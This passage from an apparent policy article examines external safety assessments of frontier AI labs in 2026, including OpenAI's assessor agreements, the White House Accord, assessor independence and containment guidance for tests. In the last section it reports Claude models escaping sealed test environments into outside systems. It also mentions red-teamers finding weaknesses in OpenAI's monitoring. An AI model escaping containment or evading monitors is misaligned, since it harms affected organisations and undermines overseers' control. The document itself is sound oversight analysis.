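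Researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access is also well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from his pledge. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

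One of OpenAI's terms lets Apollo publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered a failed test to be run again, and OpenAI declines to confirm this and withholds the logs. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know about the second test.

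Outsiders with narrow access can still find problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

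CNA reports that the White House and the companies set dates for these steps at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for setting up their controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Neither deadline had passed as of early December.

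The auditor is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This could include checking access limits. An auditor could find that all the controls worked without assessing whether the threshold was sensible or whether the company should have published the weights.

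The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline with audits of very different quality. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public may not learn what they found. The companies can choose to publish more, and OpenAI has presented its agreements with the four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord.

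### Independence, payment and the power to object

An assessor that depends on a developer for money or future access has a reason to be lenient. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

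An assessor that covers its own costs still isn't fully independent, since the developer decides whether to invite it back. METR is unusually candid about this. It explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design and some smaller judgements. METR offered participants a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. Its reviews are still valuable, but a lack of criticism in them doesn't mean there was nothing to criticize.

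Publication rights give an assessor some protection, because a developer that can't veto a report has less to gain by pressing for a more favorable one. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR tested one way to handle secrets in 2025, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risks and concluded that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. This kind of review gives readers an independent opinion on whether the missing passages matter.

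Such reviews can have gaps too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

The number of assessors also limits what they can check. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", a security specialist says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that the large banks Anthropic cites as a model have whole teams of resident examiners. Apollo's six people will have about two person-years in total to assess four broad claims about OpenAI's models. Small teams could do more by choosing one release at random and following it from the first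 test to the signed decision, because the lab's staff wouldn't know in advance which records the assessors would examine.

None of these agreements lets an assessor stop a release. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei proposed a stronger system in which qualified third parties would run mandatory tests and a government agency could block or withdraw dangerous models. This would separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether to block or withdraw it. An assessor with its own veto might come under heavy commercial pressure.

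If an assessor has no veto, its influence depends on timing, especially for open weights. The agreement should at least let the assessor submit written objections before executives approve the release, and publish them on release day if the company goes ahead.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

More outside testing also means more places where a dangerous model can escape. In 2026, Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments that should have been sealed, reached the open internet and entered the real systems of outside organisations. A setup mistake is especially serious when the model's refusals and filters are off.

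In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA advised testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit such mistakes. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend using temporary machines, giving the agent only the permissions it needs, and allowing connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They also recommend placing decoys outside the test area, so that any contact with one shows that the agent has escaped, and keeping logs that the agent cannot alter.

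Choosing who hosts the test involves a trade-off between security and independence. If the test runs on the assessor's machines, the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights, which might be easier to steal there. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see the assessor's questions and could train a later model to do well on them. Switching off all monitoring would protect the questions, but it would be dangerous, since the agencies want testers to monitor the model's reasoning and replies as well as its network traffic.

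A reasonable compromise is to run the model on isolated machines at the developer's site. The assessor would monitor the content of the test, and both sides would receive network alarms. Either side should be able to stop the test immediately. Their contract should also specify who warns the owner if the model reaches an outside system, since each side might otherwise leave this to the other.

The agencies recommend rebuilding the test from verified copies of the weights and software before resuming it after an escape. The assessor can also use the fingerprint in the release record to confirm that the restored model is the one it was testing before the incident.
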